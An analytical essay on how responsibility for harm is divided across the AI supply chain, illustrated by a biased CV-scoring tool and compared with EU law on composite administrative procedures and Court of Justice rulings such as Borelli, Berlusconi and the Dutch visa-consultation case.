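# Responsibility across the AI supply chain, examined through EU law on composite administrative procedures

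## How several companies come to share one AI system

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that help build and run an AI system. Many organisations that use AI buy it from a vendor, which has often adapted a model trained by a larger company. That company may itself rent computing power and buy data from others. If the finished system harms someone, courts and regulators have to work out which of these organisations should have prevented the harm and which should pay for it. Part of the answer is in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that gives organisations duties according to their role, and part is in product liability law. EU administrative law has older rules for a comparable problem among public authorities, which often make one decision jointly.

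### A rejected job application

Suppose a company trains a foundation model, a broadly capable model that others can use to build many applications (the AI Act calls this a "general-purpose AI model"). A software vendor fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on its clients' past hiring records to make a tool that reads CVs and gives each applicant a score out of 100. An employer buys the tool and decides to interview only people who score 70 or more. A woman with every qualification for the post scores 68 and receives an automatic rejection.

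The applicant would have scored 76 without the two-year gap in her CV. The foundation model had learned a mild association between such gaps and unreliability from its training text, which lowered her score by 3 points. The vendor's hiring records came from recruiters who also disliked gaps, which took off another 5. Either penalty alone would have left her above the employer's cutoff, but together they put her below it. The effects are not this easy to separate in real models, and nobody in the supply chain would have these figures.

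The company that trained the foundation model and placed it on the market is the model provider. The vendor is both a modifier, because it changed someone else's model, and a system provider, because it supplies the finished tool under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in its professional activity. The applicant is the affected person, meaning anyone subject to a decision or harmed by an AI system, whether or not they are a customer.

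| Party | Controls | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The foundation model's design, training data, testing and updates; the terms on which others may use it | Which posts employers fill with the tool, who applies, where the cut-off lies |
| Vendor (modifier and system provider) | The choice of hiring records for fine-tuning; how the tool turns a CV into a score | The foundation model's training data; what each employer does with the scores |
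| Employer (deployer) | The choice of tool, the cut-off, whether a person checks rejections | How either company trained and tested its part |
| Applicant (affected person) | Her own application | Whether software scored her, who made it, what counted against her |

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same spread of knowledge in general terms. The developer of a model knows its limitations but not its eventual uses. The company that adapts the model is often smaller and less technically able, yet it prepares the model for the setting in which harm occurs. The organisation that finally uses it understands that setting best and may know nothing of defects that others found further up. (Their labels differ from the AI Act's: they call the adapting company the "deployer" and the employer the "user".)

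*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes nearly the same hiring chain. A recruitment-software company fine-tunes a foundation model on its clients' data and sells the service to employers and agencies. In Brown's example, the company uses an API, a connection that lets its programs send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. The provider can then block some uses and monitor others. If the company downloads the model instead, the provider keeps little control and may never learn that the company exists.

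### What "responsible" can mean

Lawyers and policymakers use "responsibility" in at least three senses. It can mean the duties a company owes before anyone suffers harm. For example, the vendor may have to test its tool for bias, and the model provider may have to document how it trained the model. It can mean a duty to compensate the applicant afterwards for the chance she lost. It can also mean a public authority's task of supervising the companies, with power to inspect, order changes or impose fines. For foundation models in the EU, that authority is the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that also supervises some AI systems.

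These can arise separately. An authority can fine the employer without the applicant receiving anything, and a vendor that ran every legally required test may still have to pay where liability does not depend on fault. They can also arise in the same case. Brown imagines a regulator that requires fairness testing of mortgage software and takes action against a bank if the software still turns out to be biased. The bank may have to work with suppliers all the way up the chain to meet the requirement.

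Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, start from the harm and sort the possible responses to it: halting it, correcting it, paying for it, or preventing it in the first place. Preventing and paying match the duties and the compensation just described. Halting and correcting fit less easily, because the power to do them is divided. The employer can reconsider the woman's application tomorrow, but only the vendor or the model provider can change how the tool treats gaps in a CV. (Hopkins and colleagues call halting the harm "recourse". In liability law recourse is the right of a party that has paid to recover a share from others who were also responsible.)

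### The size and shape of the network

The hiring example has two technology companies in it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, charts the real network, starting from 36 model providers, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral. Cen and colleagues ran Google searches on each provider for every month from November 2022 to October 2026, using words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing", and collected more than 13,000 public documents, mainly news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model read each document twice and recorded which organisations dealt with each other, in what way and in which direction. The full dataset contains about 9,700 organisations. For most of the analysis, Cen and colleagues dropped rarely mentioned names and unclear ties, which left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. Of the 50 records they checked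 by hand, 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and four had sources they could no longer consult.

They measure dependence partly by counting the organisations within two steps downstream of a company. In the hiring example, the vendor is one step from the model provider and the employer is two. Counting only established supply of goods, services or access, they found 1,019 organisations for Google, 952 for Microsoft, 924 for Anthropic and 852 for OpenAI. Some of the second steps pass through another very large company. For example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models under a licence for Microsoft's cloud service.

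They measured concentration on the links between companies alone.

| Part of the network | Companies | Top tenth's share of links | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

The last column comes from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' shares. The reciprocal of the index is the number of equally sized companies that would produce the same score. In the model part of the network, 1,204 companies take part, but the links are about as concentrated as if 28 equally sized companies held all of them.

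The way the dataset was built limits how reliable these figures are. Cen and colleagues searched for 36 model providers by name, so those companies were likely to end up near the centre, and they acknowledge that this skews the rankings. The dataset counts a link again in each month that a document reports it, so the figures reflect press attention as well as business. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, appear as linked in all 48 months. The dataset also doesn't record prices for the links. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration, which seems plausible, but they did not test it.

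They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures give conflicting results. After a dip in 2023, the top tenth's share rose, as did the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. But the equivalent number of equal companies also rose, which indicates a more even spread. The high level of concentration is therefore better supported than the increase.

The most connected companies also link clusters of organisations to one another. In the model part of the network, OpenAI has 213 neighbours outside its own cluster and Google has 177. Cen and colleagues infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of these companies. They may be right, but that sensitivity depends heavily on how easily customers could switch to another supplier, which the dataset does not record.

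The map has the least detail on the supply relationships the applicant would need to trace, because an employer's purchase of a hiring tool seldom makes the news and a private contract leaves no public trace. It does show that supply relationships run from a handful of companies to many hundreds of others within two steps. A defect in a widely used model could spread through these relationships to organisations that have no contract with the company that trained it.

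### Why responsibility gets lost

The problem of "many hands" is that when many people have contributed to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems in 1996, pointing out that groups and organisations produce them, often with components from elsewhere. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that AI services have changed the problem because the contributors are now separate companies. Each company keeps control of its own part while others use it, and the set of companies can differ from one use of a system to the next.

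Each company also sees only a small part of the supply chain. It will generally know whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but it may not know who else is involved. Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which an actor cannot see its "accountability horizon". Even within that horizon, a company's information is incomplete, since it can know who a supplier is without knowing how the supplier trained its model.

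This undermines the duties meant to apply before harm occurs. Assessing the hiring tool's risks requires knowing how the two technology companies trained it, which the employer does not know, and how the employer will use it, which the model provider does not know. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no actor knows enough about both training and use, or has enough control over both, to assess the risks reliably. They also doubt that risk management, on which the draft AI Act of the time relied, is a suitable way to govern such chains.

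That last step is probably too strong. The argument is conceptual, with no measurement of how far companies can see, and the horizon must vary a good deal. A vendor with four large clients may know exactly where each sets its cut-off. A company that trains, sells and uses its own model already has most of the information. Hopkins and colleagues observe that large business customers can exert real influence on model providers, while users in general often have little view of what happens upstream. The horizon therefore depends partly on bargaining power, and a small employer will have a nearer one than a bank.

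The central claim has held up better. *Position is Power* (2025) finds the same lack of visibility in system prompts, the standing instructions given to a language model before the user's text. Each organisation in a chain can add its own prompt but cannot see the others'. If the vendor had instructed the model to favour continuous employment, the employer could not read that instruction. *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, which draws on interviews with 71 practitioners, reports that people may rely on a supplier too much or too little when they lack knowledge of the chain or when power is uneven. Records that might provide this knowledge are often missing. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts more than two million of them, and cites research showing that dependencies among language models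 are often implicit and poorly tracked.

Even a careful employer can therefore miss a risk, for one of three reasons that Reed and colleagues distinguish. The supplier may know of the risk and keep it confidential, or may not know of it. The risk may also appear only when different companies' parts work together, as with the 3 points and the 5.

Contracts and developers' attitudes also account for some of the ignorance. Cobbe and colleagues describe large providers that offer standard, take-it-or-leave-it terms, disclaim liability for what happens through their services, and reserve the right to change or withdraw them. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who readily acknowledged harms but nearly always thought that dealing with them was someone else's job.

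Brown's own remedy, proposed in June 2023 while the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, was for information to move in both directions along the supply chain. The model provider would test the foundation model for bias, since only it had the necessary access, and keep its documentation up to date. The recruitment-software company would do the same for its own changes, and employers would report faults back up the chain. Brown conceded that making information available does not mean that anyone will act on it. Another limit is that, in the report's hiring example, the documents go to the software company, employers and two British regulators, but not to the applicant.

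Public authorities in the EU have long divided some decisions in a similar way. One authority proposes or objects, another issues the decision, and the person concerned may be unable to tell whose judgement settled the matter. Courts and legislators have had to work out which contribution that person can challenge, what the authorities must tell her, and who pays if they were wrong. Their answers bind public bodies and apply to private AI companies only by analogy, but they address the rejected applicant's position.

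## Composite procedures and the question of who really decided

In a composite administrative procedure, authorities from more than one legal system contribute to a single decision under EU law. Typically, a national authority examines an application and an EU body, such as the European Commission, then issues the decision. EU legislators have set up such procedures for medicines, genetically modified organisms, regional funding, bank supervision and fish farms. Some involve authorities from several member states, with or without an EU body.

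*An Administrative Crack in the EU's Rule of Law* (Brito Bastos, 2020) focuses on procedures that start with a national authority and end with an EU one. The EU authority cannot act until the national authority has finished its stage. Brito Bastos distinguishes four roles that the national authority can play.

| National authority's role | Example | What is left to the EU authority |
|---|---|---|
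| Adopts a binding preparatory act | Approving a regional food name for protection, where nobody objects | It must register the name |
| Adopts a provisional act | Suspending sales of a food that may be unsafe | It can confirm, amend or reject the suspension |
| Proposes a non-binding draft | Assessing the risks of a detergent | It can decide differently |
| Forwards files | Passing on an application to sell genetically modified food | It decides the substance of the case |

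A preparatory act is a step that feeds into another authority's final decision. If a national authority's preparatory act is binding, that authority has in effect already made the decision. For example, a 2006 EU regulation on maize imports left national authorities to judge which applications for import licences were eligible, and the Commission checked only that traders had not applied in more than one country. Brito Bastos describes such procedures as extremely rare. In nearly all composite procedures, the EU authority has discretion over the final decision.

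### Two sets of courts

Only the EU's own courts, the Court of Justice and the General Court below it, can review the decisions of EU authorities, and only national courts can review those of national authorities. Legal scholars call this rule "double exclusivity". It dates from the 1950s and is based on the assumption that a single authority makes each decision.

At least two authorities take part in a composite decision. Suppose a national authority misreads an application and an EU authority adopts its proposal. A national court cannot annul the EU decision, and an EU court has no general power over the national authority. The national court may also refuse to hear a complaint about the proposal, because a proposal does not yet change anyone's legal position. The applicant could then lose in both courts without any judge reviewing the mistake.

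Procedures that run the other way, from an EU authority to a national one, cause less trouble. A national court that doubts the validity of the EU contribution can ask the Court of Justice about it through a preliminary reference. The Court of Justice has no matching procedure for referring questions of national law to national courts.

### Borelli: a national act that binds

The Court of Justice first dealt with the problem in 1992, in a case about an oil mill. Vanhamme (1994), in *Case Law*, gives the facts. Oleificio Borelli, an Italian company, applied in 1988 for money from a European agricultural fund to build a mill in Liguria. The Commission awarded the grants, but only to projects that the competent national authority had endorsed. The region of Liguria supported the application at first, but the Commission gave priority to other applications. When the application came up again in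 the 1990 round, the region issued a negative opinion, so the Commission could no longer award the grant.

Borelli asked the Court of Justice to annul both the Commission's refusal and the region's opinion. *Composite Procedures and Judicial Review in the Single Resolution Mechanism* (Markakis, 2020) sets out the Court's reasoning. The Court had no jurisdiction over a national authority's act, even one that formed part of a European procedure. Because the region's opinion required the Commission to refuse, a flaw in the opinion could not make the refusal unlawful. The Italian courts therefore had to rule on the opinion, after asking the Court of Justice about any point of EU law they were unsure of.

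That could have left Borelli without a remedy if Italian courts had treated the opinion as a preparatory step they could not review. The Court prevented this by requiring national courts to review a binding preparatory act on the same terms as a final decision by the same authority. The region's opinion thus became a challengeable contribution, meaning one that a court or authority can examine and correct at the affected person's request.

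*Judicial Annulment of National Preparatory Acts and the Effects on Final Union Administrative Decisions* identifies a problem of timing that Borelli left unresolved. A national case can take years, and the EU authority may issue its decision in the meantime. If the national court then finds the national act unlawful, the EU decision based on it is still in force, and the deadline for challenging that decision has probably passed. The Court addressed this problem in Jeanningros (January 2020), where it held that the national case must continue even after the EU authority has decided. If the national court finds the preparatory act invalid, the EU authority should revoke the decision based on it.

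Jeanningros makes the national lawsuit worth pursuing, but it relies on the EU authority to act on the result. National courts have no formal channel for telling the Commission how such a case ended. It is also unclear what the successful party could do if the Commission knew of the ruling but left its decision in place.

### Berlusconi: an EU authority free to disagree

Borelli did not cover the much more common procedures in which the EU authority can depart from the national proposal. The Court of Justice had partly indicated its view on these in the 1990s, in disputes over the European Social Fund. National authorities had proposed cuts to recipients' funding, and the Commission argued that complaints about the cuts belonged in national courts. The Court disagreed, because the Commission took legal responsibility for a cut whether or not a national authority had proposed it. This established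 that EU courts could hear such complaints, but left open whether national courts had to refuse them.

The Court went that far in December 2018, in a case involving Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, and his holding company, Fininvest. Dermine and Eliantonio (2019) trace the history in their *Case Note* on the judgment. In the 1990s, Fininvest acquired about 30% of Mediolanum, a financial group that included a bank. Major shareholders in banks must have a good reputation, and in 2013 Berlusconi was convicted of tax fraud. In 2014 the Bank of Italy ordered Fininvest to reduce its stake below 10%, but the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, annulled the order in March 2016. By then the bank had absorbed its parent company in a merger. The Bank of Italy and the European Central Bank (ECB) considered that the merger had given Fininvest a new holding, which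 needed fresh approval.

Under the EU's rules on bank supervision, the national supervisor assesses an acquisition of this kind and sends a draft decision to the ECB but not to the applicant. The ECB then makes its own assessment and may reach a different conclusion. Here the Bank of Italy proposed opposing the acquisition because of Berlusconi's reputation, and the ECB opposed it in October 2016.

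Berlusconi and Fininvest asked the General Court to annul the ECB's decision. They also asked the Council of State to annul the Bank of Italy's draft, which they said disregarded that court's judgment of March 2016. The Council of State asked the Court of Justice which court had jurisdiction.

The Court of Justice held that only the EU courts may review the Bank of Italy's preparatory acts, whatever type of lawsuit the applicant brings in a national court and whatever its arguments. When the EU courts review the ECB's decision, they must also examine any defect in those acts that could affect the decision's validity. The Court called this a "single judicial review" and held that it can begin only after the EU authority has issued the final decision. It relied on the duty of sincere cooperation between the EU and its member states, and on the risk that two courts would reach different conclusions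 about the same procedure.

The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had reached the same result by different reasoning. The EU courts refuse to review an EU authority's intermediate steps before it has taken a final position. The Advocate General thought the same logic applied when a national authority took those steps.

### Power to decide and actual influence

Taken together, Borelli and Berlusconi make judicial review follow the decisive authority, the one whose discretion fixes the content of the final decision. If the national act binds the EU authority, national courts review it. If the EU authority can decide otherwise, the EU courts review the whole procedure. Dermine and Eliantonio find a justification for this in who is answerable for the error. An EU authority that could have rejected a faulty proposal has made the fault its own by accepting it, whereas one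 that had no choice neither made the error nor endorsed it. (When an early error makes the final decision unlawful is a separate question, which lawyers discuss as derivative illegality.)

This test depends on whether the EU authority has the legal power to disagree, not on how often it uses that power. The ECB was new to bank supervision when these procedures began, and Dermine and Eliantonio note how much it stood to gain from national supervisors' staff, experience and inside knowledge. An authority in that position might accept nearly every draft it receives and still be the decisive authority in law. The employer that rejected the job applicant is in a comparable position because it was free to interview her despite her score, although the test applies only to public authorities.

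Relying on legal power has the benefit that a court can identify who holds it from the legislation, without investigating who influenced whom. But the legislation is not always clear. The Iccrea Banca judgment of 2019 extended the Berlusconi rule to bank resolution, the EU's system for dealing with failing banks. Markakis uses the case to show that a wrong guess about who holds the power can have serious consequences.

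Iccrea Banca is an Italian bank that provides services to a network of cooperative banks. About 190 of them had joined a group it formed to borrow from the ECB. Banks in the eurozone pay into a common resolution fund, and the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, calculates how much each owes. Iccrea sued the Bank of Italy in an Italian court because it believed the Bank of Italy had wrongly counted liabilities between Iccrea and the cooperative banks, and had failed to tell the Board about the special features of Iccrea's network.

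The Court of Justice held that the Board alone decided the contributions and that the Bank of Italy merely supported it. An Italian court could not review the information the Bank of Italy had supplied, or order it to supply something different before the Board decided. It also could not undo the result later by annulling the notice of the amount Iccrea owed. Iccrea should have challenged the Board's decisions in the EU courts. It had challenged one too late and the other not at all, so the Court refused to consider its complaint about the common fund. The Court did rule on Iccrea's contributions to a separate Italian fund, and it ruled against Iccrea.

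Suing the Board directly is the correct route, and it works for those who take it in time. In 2020 the General Court annulled the Board's calculations for several other banks that had done so. But the parties to Iccrea's own case disagreed about whether the Bank of Italy was an intermediary or a real decision-maker, and the Advocate General acknowledged the legal uncertainty. Markakis expects cautious litigants to sue in both national and EU courts until the Court of Justice has classified the procedure in question, but anyone who cannot afford two lawsuits has to guess which court is the right one.

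Dermine and Eliantonio point to procedures that fit the test poorly. The authorisation of genetically modified organisms has several stages, during which authorities in other member states can raise objections. It is unclear which court should review an objection or supplied information, as opposed to a formal draft. Procedures that involve only national authorities are harder still, because neither judgment deals with them and each country's courts normally review only that country's authorities.

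### The case against the European Central Bank

The 2018 judgment settled where Berlusconi and Fininvest had to bring their complaints about the Bank of Italy, so the Council of State dismissed the case before it for lack of jurisdiction. The two applicants then added those complaints to their action against the ECB, pending in the General Court since December 2016. They argued, among other things, that the Bank of Italy's draft was void under Italian law because it contradicted a final judgment.

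In May 2022, the General Court upheld the ECB's decision and refused to consider the added complaints because they had come too late. Under its rules of procedure, a party may add new arguments during a case only if they rest on matters of law or fact that have emerged since it began. The General Court held that the 2018 judgment was not such a matter, because a preliminary ruling only declares what the law has always meant. The applicants should therefore have known in 2016 that the EU courts were the right place for these arguments.

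Magliari (2022), in *Composite procedures and judicial protection*, calls the General Court's decision a "Pilate's judgment", after the Roman governor who washed his hands of responsibility for a death sentence, and says the court "decided not to decide". Magliari objects partly because preliminary rulings sometimes change the law in effect, though not formally. For example, the principle that EU law prevails over national law came from a preliminary ruling. Magliari also considers the 2018 judgment new enough to justify new arguments.

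The criticism seems fair. The General Court applied an orthodox view of preliminary rulings, but the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, had been unsure enough of the answer to ask. Both courts declined to examine the Bank of Italy's draft, the Council of State because it lacked jurisdiction and the General Court because the applicants had not raised these complaints when they first sued the ECB. Magliari also points to another complaint that the General Court left unanswered for the same reason. An Italian court can ask Italy's constitutional court whether an Italian banking law is constitutional, but the EU courts cannot. Moving the whole dispute to the EU level therefore deprived the applicants of that protection.

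On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Fininvest v ECB and Others* (2024), set aside the General Court's judgment and annulled the ECB's decision. It held that there had been no acquisition in 2016 for the ECB to oppose, a ground that had little to do with composite procedures. The Bank of Italy's 2014 order had given Fininvest 30 months to sell its shares above 9.99% and had suspended the votes attached to them, but Fininvest had not sold any. The General Court had wrongly treated the order as a sale, as if Fininvest's stake had fallen to 9.99% and then returned to 30.16% when the Council of State annulled the order. The merger, which turned an indirect holding into a direct one, was not an acquisition either. Fininvest had held its stake since 1996, and the EU rules on acquisitions did not apply retroactively.

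The applicants thus won almost eight years after the ECB's decision, by which time Berlusconi had died. They had also appealed against the General Court's refusal to hear their late arguments. The Court of Justice did not need to examine that point, so the case ended without showing how an EU court would review a national supervisor's preparatory acts.

### Breaches of national law

The unanswered question matters most when the national authority has broken a rule that exists only in national law. EU legislation on composite procedures usually regulates part of the national stage and leaves the rest to each country's administrative law. Brito Bastos argues that in most composite procedures no court can enforce those national rules.

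In one of the article's examples, a fish farm needs a permit to raise non-native species. If the farm is likely to affect the environment across a border, the Commission decides on the basis of a national draft. The EU regulation does not say whether people affected within the country have a right to be heard, but Portuguese law gives municipalities that right in defence of public health and the environment. Suppose the Portuguese ministry sends the Commission a favourable draft without properly hearing a coastal municipality, and the Commission grants the permit.

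Under Berlusconi, Portuguese courts cannot review the draft because it does not bind the Commission. The municipality would have to rely on the EU courts, and Brito Bastos gives three reasons why they cannot help. First, they have no jurisdiction to apply national law, which they treat as a matter of fact. Second, EU law is supposed to apply uniformly. If the EU courts applied national law, a Commission permit would be invalid when the procedure began in Portugal and valid when an identical one began in a country that gives municipalities no such right. Third, EU law is supposed to be autonomous, so only EU law can determine whether an EU decision is valid, but national law would enter through the preparatory act, which Brito Bastos compares to a Trojan horse.

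The same would apply to national rules on quorums, conflicts of interest and consultation of advisory bodies. An authority could break any of them in a composite procedure, and no court could correct the breach. Brito Bastos regards this as a failure of the rule of law that the courts could not have avoided under the present Treaties.

One of three possible exceptions is specific to banking, where legislation requires the ECB to apply national laws that implement EU directives. The Advocate General in Berlusconi thought that this requirement also extended the EU courts' jurisdiction. Brito Bastos doubts that ordinary legislation can enlarge a jurisdiction that the Treaties define, and points out that much general administrative law does not implement any directive.

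Another exception covers principles that EU and national law share, such as the right to be heard. EU courts have annulled final decisions because a national authority denied someone a hearing and the EU authority did not correct this. But they enforce only the EU version of the right. If national law also grants an oral hearing or a chance to comment on the draft, that extra protection remains unenforceable.

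The last possible exception is for preparatory acts by an authority that plainly had no power to adopt them. In a case about the EU's terrorist blacklist, the General Court consulted British law to confirm that the Home Secretary was a competent authority. Brito Bastos infers that the court could also have found the opposite, but expects such cases to be rare.

Other scholars disagree about whether the gap exists or has to exist. Giorgio Gaja, whose view Brito Bastos discusses, has argued that the Court of Justice should examine every question relevant to an EU act's validity, including questions of national law. The Court has expanded its role before, by reviewing acts of the European Parliament when the Treaties did not provide for it. Brito Bastos replies that even if the Court had jurisdiction, uniformity and autonomy would remain obstacles.

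Magliari reads Berlusconi as having already given EU courts the power to test a composite decision against national law, including national procedural law. The main support for this reading is the Court's statement that the nature of the applicant's arguments is immaterial. But in Markakis's account of the judgment, that statement concerns arguments made to persuade a national court to review the preparatory act. It establishes that national courts must decline the case, but not that EU courts will apply national law in their place.

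Dermine and Eliantonio are more cautious and think the Court has not yet answered the question. In their view, EU courts would clearly harm the rule of law by ignoring national rules, but would have practical trouble applying them. EU judges may know little about the national system, and it is uncertain how far they could investigate the facts of the national stage or what they should do when national courts have not settled what a rule means. In 2019 the Court of Justice directly annulled a Latvian authority's decision to suspend the governor of the country's central bank, the first time an EU court had annulled a national act. Dermine and Eliantonio consider the judgment a possible precedent for annulling national supervisors' drafts, but a distant one, because a specific provision on central bank governors gave the Court that power.

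Nobody in this debate has measured how often the gap harms anyone. Brito Bastos argues from legal principle, and Markakis notes that litigants in EU banking cases do not often complain of a defect in the national act. This may be because few defects occur, because applicants do not learn of them, or because their lawyers see no point in raising them. The gap is probably widest in countries whose administrative law gives people much more protection than EU law does.

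Closing the gap completely would require changing the Treaties so that EU courts could apply national law and invalidate EU decisions on that basis. Some scholars have proposed "reverse preliminary references", through which the Court of Justice could ask a national court what a national rule means. Brito Bastos thinks these would not be enough alone and that member states are unlikely to agree to the wider reform soon. EU legislation could instead regulate the national stages in more detail, making more of the rules EU law, which EU courts can enforce. Member states might resist that as well, and the EU has no general power to harmonise their administrative law.

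Brito Bastos also suggests a remedy outside the courts. National and EU officials from the authorities involved in a procedure could sit on a review board with a mandate to apply national law, much as the ECB already does in banking. Such a board could hear the municipality's complaint about the fish farm, but it would raise the question of which court should review the board's decisions.

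## What the affected person must be told, and when an early error spoils the result

Borelli, Berlusconi and Iccrea all knew which authorities had taken part in the decisions they challenged, but had difficulty finding the right court. Other people do not get as far as looking for a court, because the decision they receive does not say which authorities took part in it.

A contribution is traceable if the affected person can find out who made it and on what grounds. The person may be able to trace a contribution but not challenge it, or the reverse. In the fish-farm example from *An Administrative Crack in the EU's Rule of Law*, the municipality knows which ministry failed to hear it, but no court can enforce its right to be heard. Two people who applied for Dutch visas might have been able to get help from a foreign court, but they did not know in which country.

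### Two refused visas

The Court of Justice's *Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2020), also known as R.N.N.S. and K.A., concerns visas for stays of up to 90 days. Because these visas normally let the holder travel in other member states too, a member state can require the others to consult it before they issue one to nationals of particular countries. The consulted state has seven calendar days to object, and if it doesn't reply, it is treated as having no objection.

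R.N.N.S., an Egyptian living in Egypt, applied in June 2017 for a visa to visit his parents-in-law in the Netherlands. Twelve days later the Dutch foreign minister refused it because Hungary had objected. K.A., a Syrian living in Saudi Arabia, wanted to visit her children in the Netherlands. The minister refused her a visa in January 2018 because Germany had objected.

Both received a standard form with 11 boxes for the possible reasons. The minister had ticked the sixth, for applicants whom one or more member states considered a threat to public policy, internal security, public health or international relations. The form did not name Hungary or Germany, or indicate which of the four grounds applied.

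K.A. guessed that Germany was responsible and asked the minister to find out why it had objected. The minister rejected her complaint and later argued that EU visa law did not require him to ask Germany for its reasons or to pass them on. R.N.N.S. learned of Hungary's role only after he sued. He then contacted Hungarian diplomatic missions in several countries, but they did not tell him the reasons or which Hungarian authority had objected.

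The Dutch court hearing both cases asked the Court of Justice whether this was compatible with the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. According to the Migration Law Clinic's *CJEU Judgment Visa Consultation and the Right to an Effective Remedy*, the clinic had argued in an expert opinion that it was not. The Court of Justice agreed that the applicants had received too little information. People need the reasons for a decision in order to judge whether a lawsuit is worth bringing, and courts need them in order to review it. A refusal based on another state's objection must therefore give:

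- the member state that objected;
- the specific ground for the objection;
- the essence of the reasons behind it, "where appropriate";
- the authority the applicant can contact to find out what remedies exist in that state.

The third item is the weakest because the Court did not say when an authority may leave out the essence of the reasons, and a state that objects on security grounds will often want to keep them secret. If R.N.N.S. had learned only that Hungary considered him a threat to internal security, he would have known which state to sue but would not have known which specific allegations to contest.

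Even the original form told him that another state was involved, which is more than the rejected job applicant may learn about the companies behind her score. (The AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation, but they have to ask the deployer for it.)

### A second case abroad

The other half of the ruling limits what Dutch courts can do with this information. They can check that the refusal contains the required information and that the Dutch authorities consulted the other state correctly, for example that Hungary's objection concerned R.N.N.S. and not someone else. But only Hungarian courts can decide whether Hungary was right to consider him a threat. An applicant who can rebut the accusation may therefore have to sue in two countries.

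Frasca (2020), in *Court of Justice of the European Union, judgement of 24 november 2020*, points out that the applicant usually has no ties to the objecting state and may not know its language, legal system or procedures. Frasca also thinks the clearer information could discourage appeals, even though it helps applicants judge their chances. The Dutch court had warned that it could not tell whether either applicant had any effective remedy in Hungary or Germany.

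The Court of Justice tried to reduce the burden in paragraph 54 of its judgment. The state that refuses the visa must have procedural rules that help protect the applicant's rights. It could, for example, ask the objecting state for information or allow that state's authorities to take part in the appeal. Any other mechanism is acceptable if it ensures that the appeal is not finally dismissed before the applicant has had a practical chance to exercise those rights. A Dutch court could presumably satisfy this by pausing its case while the applicant sued in Hungary. The referring court had asked whether it had to do so, but the Court of Justice did not answer directly.

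Paragraph 54 protects applicants from losing in the Netherlands before they have had time to act elsewhere, but it does not solve the larger problem. As Frasca notes, the Court only lists possible mechanisms. The paragraph does not expressly oblige Hungary to answer a Dutch request, and R.N.N.S.'s own enquiries had been unsuccessful. Even if Hungary joined the Dutch case and explained itself fully, the Dutch judges could not rule on whether its explanation was sound.

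The applicant's best leverage is probably indirect, through the Dutch courts. If Hungary refuses to give a ground for its objection, the Dutch refusal cannot state one, and a Dutch court can find the refusal defective. But the minister could then issue a new refusal with the missing details. The judgment also leaves open what the Netherlands must do if a Hungarian court later finds the objection unlawful.

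Despite the objection, the Netherlands could still issue a visa valid only on its own territory. Frasca therefore concludes that an objection is not a veto. That is correct in law, but a state can do this only exceptionally, for humanitarian reasons, in the national interest or because of international obligations. A visit to parents-in-law may not qualify. Frasca also notes that no data on these consultations are available, so it is hard to know how often an objection leads to refusal.

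### Whose reasons the decision must contain

EU courts had already considered how far an EU institution must explain a decision that rests on a national authority's view. The Commission had reduced a training grant that Branco, a Portuguese company, had received from the European Social Fund. In the Court of First Instance's *Eugénio Branco Ldª v Commission of the European Communities* (1995), the Commission argued that it owed Branco no reasons because the Portuguese authority had made the decision and the Commission had merely approved that authority's proposal.

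The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, rejected this argument because the Commission was legally responsible for such cuts, whoever had proposed them. The Commission could give its reasons in the decision or refer clearly to a national document that set them out, but the decision did neither. The Commission said that Branco could have learned the reasons during a Portuguese audit, but the court held that even a proper explanation by the Portuguese authority could not justify a decision that did not refer to it.

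In *Kingdom of Sweden v. Commission of the European Communities and Others* (2007), IFAW, an animal-welfare organisation, had asked the Commission for documents about an industrial project on a protected nature site. Under EU rules, a member state can ask the Commission not to release that state's documents without its agreement. The Commission treated a state's objection as a veto and refused to release them. The Court of Justice held that referring to the objection was not enough to justify the refusal.

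The Court annulled the refusal. A state can object only on the grounds listed in the EU regulation on access to documents, and it must explain which of them applies. The Commission cannot accept an objection that gives no reasons. If the state still gives none when asked, the Commission must release the document unless it sees a ground for secrecy itself. If the Commission refuses access, its decision must set out the state's reasons, not just record that the state objected.

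The two judgments are compatible if the test is whether the affected person can read the reasons. The EU authority can refer back to a national document when it is only confirming a national proposal and the person has access to a document that explains the proposal clearly. When the national authority's facts or arguments settle the outcome and the person has not seen them, the EU authority needs to repeat them. Grant recipients deal with their national authority throughout, so they will often have its letters. IFAW had asked the Commission for the documents and depended on it to learn why the state had objected.

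The 2007 judgment also made the state's objection challengeable in the EU courts. Under Borelli, national courts review contributions that bind an EU authority, and a properly reasoned objection obliges the Commission to refuse access. The Court of Justice distinguished Borelli because, under the access rules, the state and the Commission were applying the same list of exceptions to one request rather than exercising separate powers with different purposes. One court could therefore review the result.

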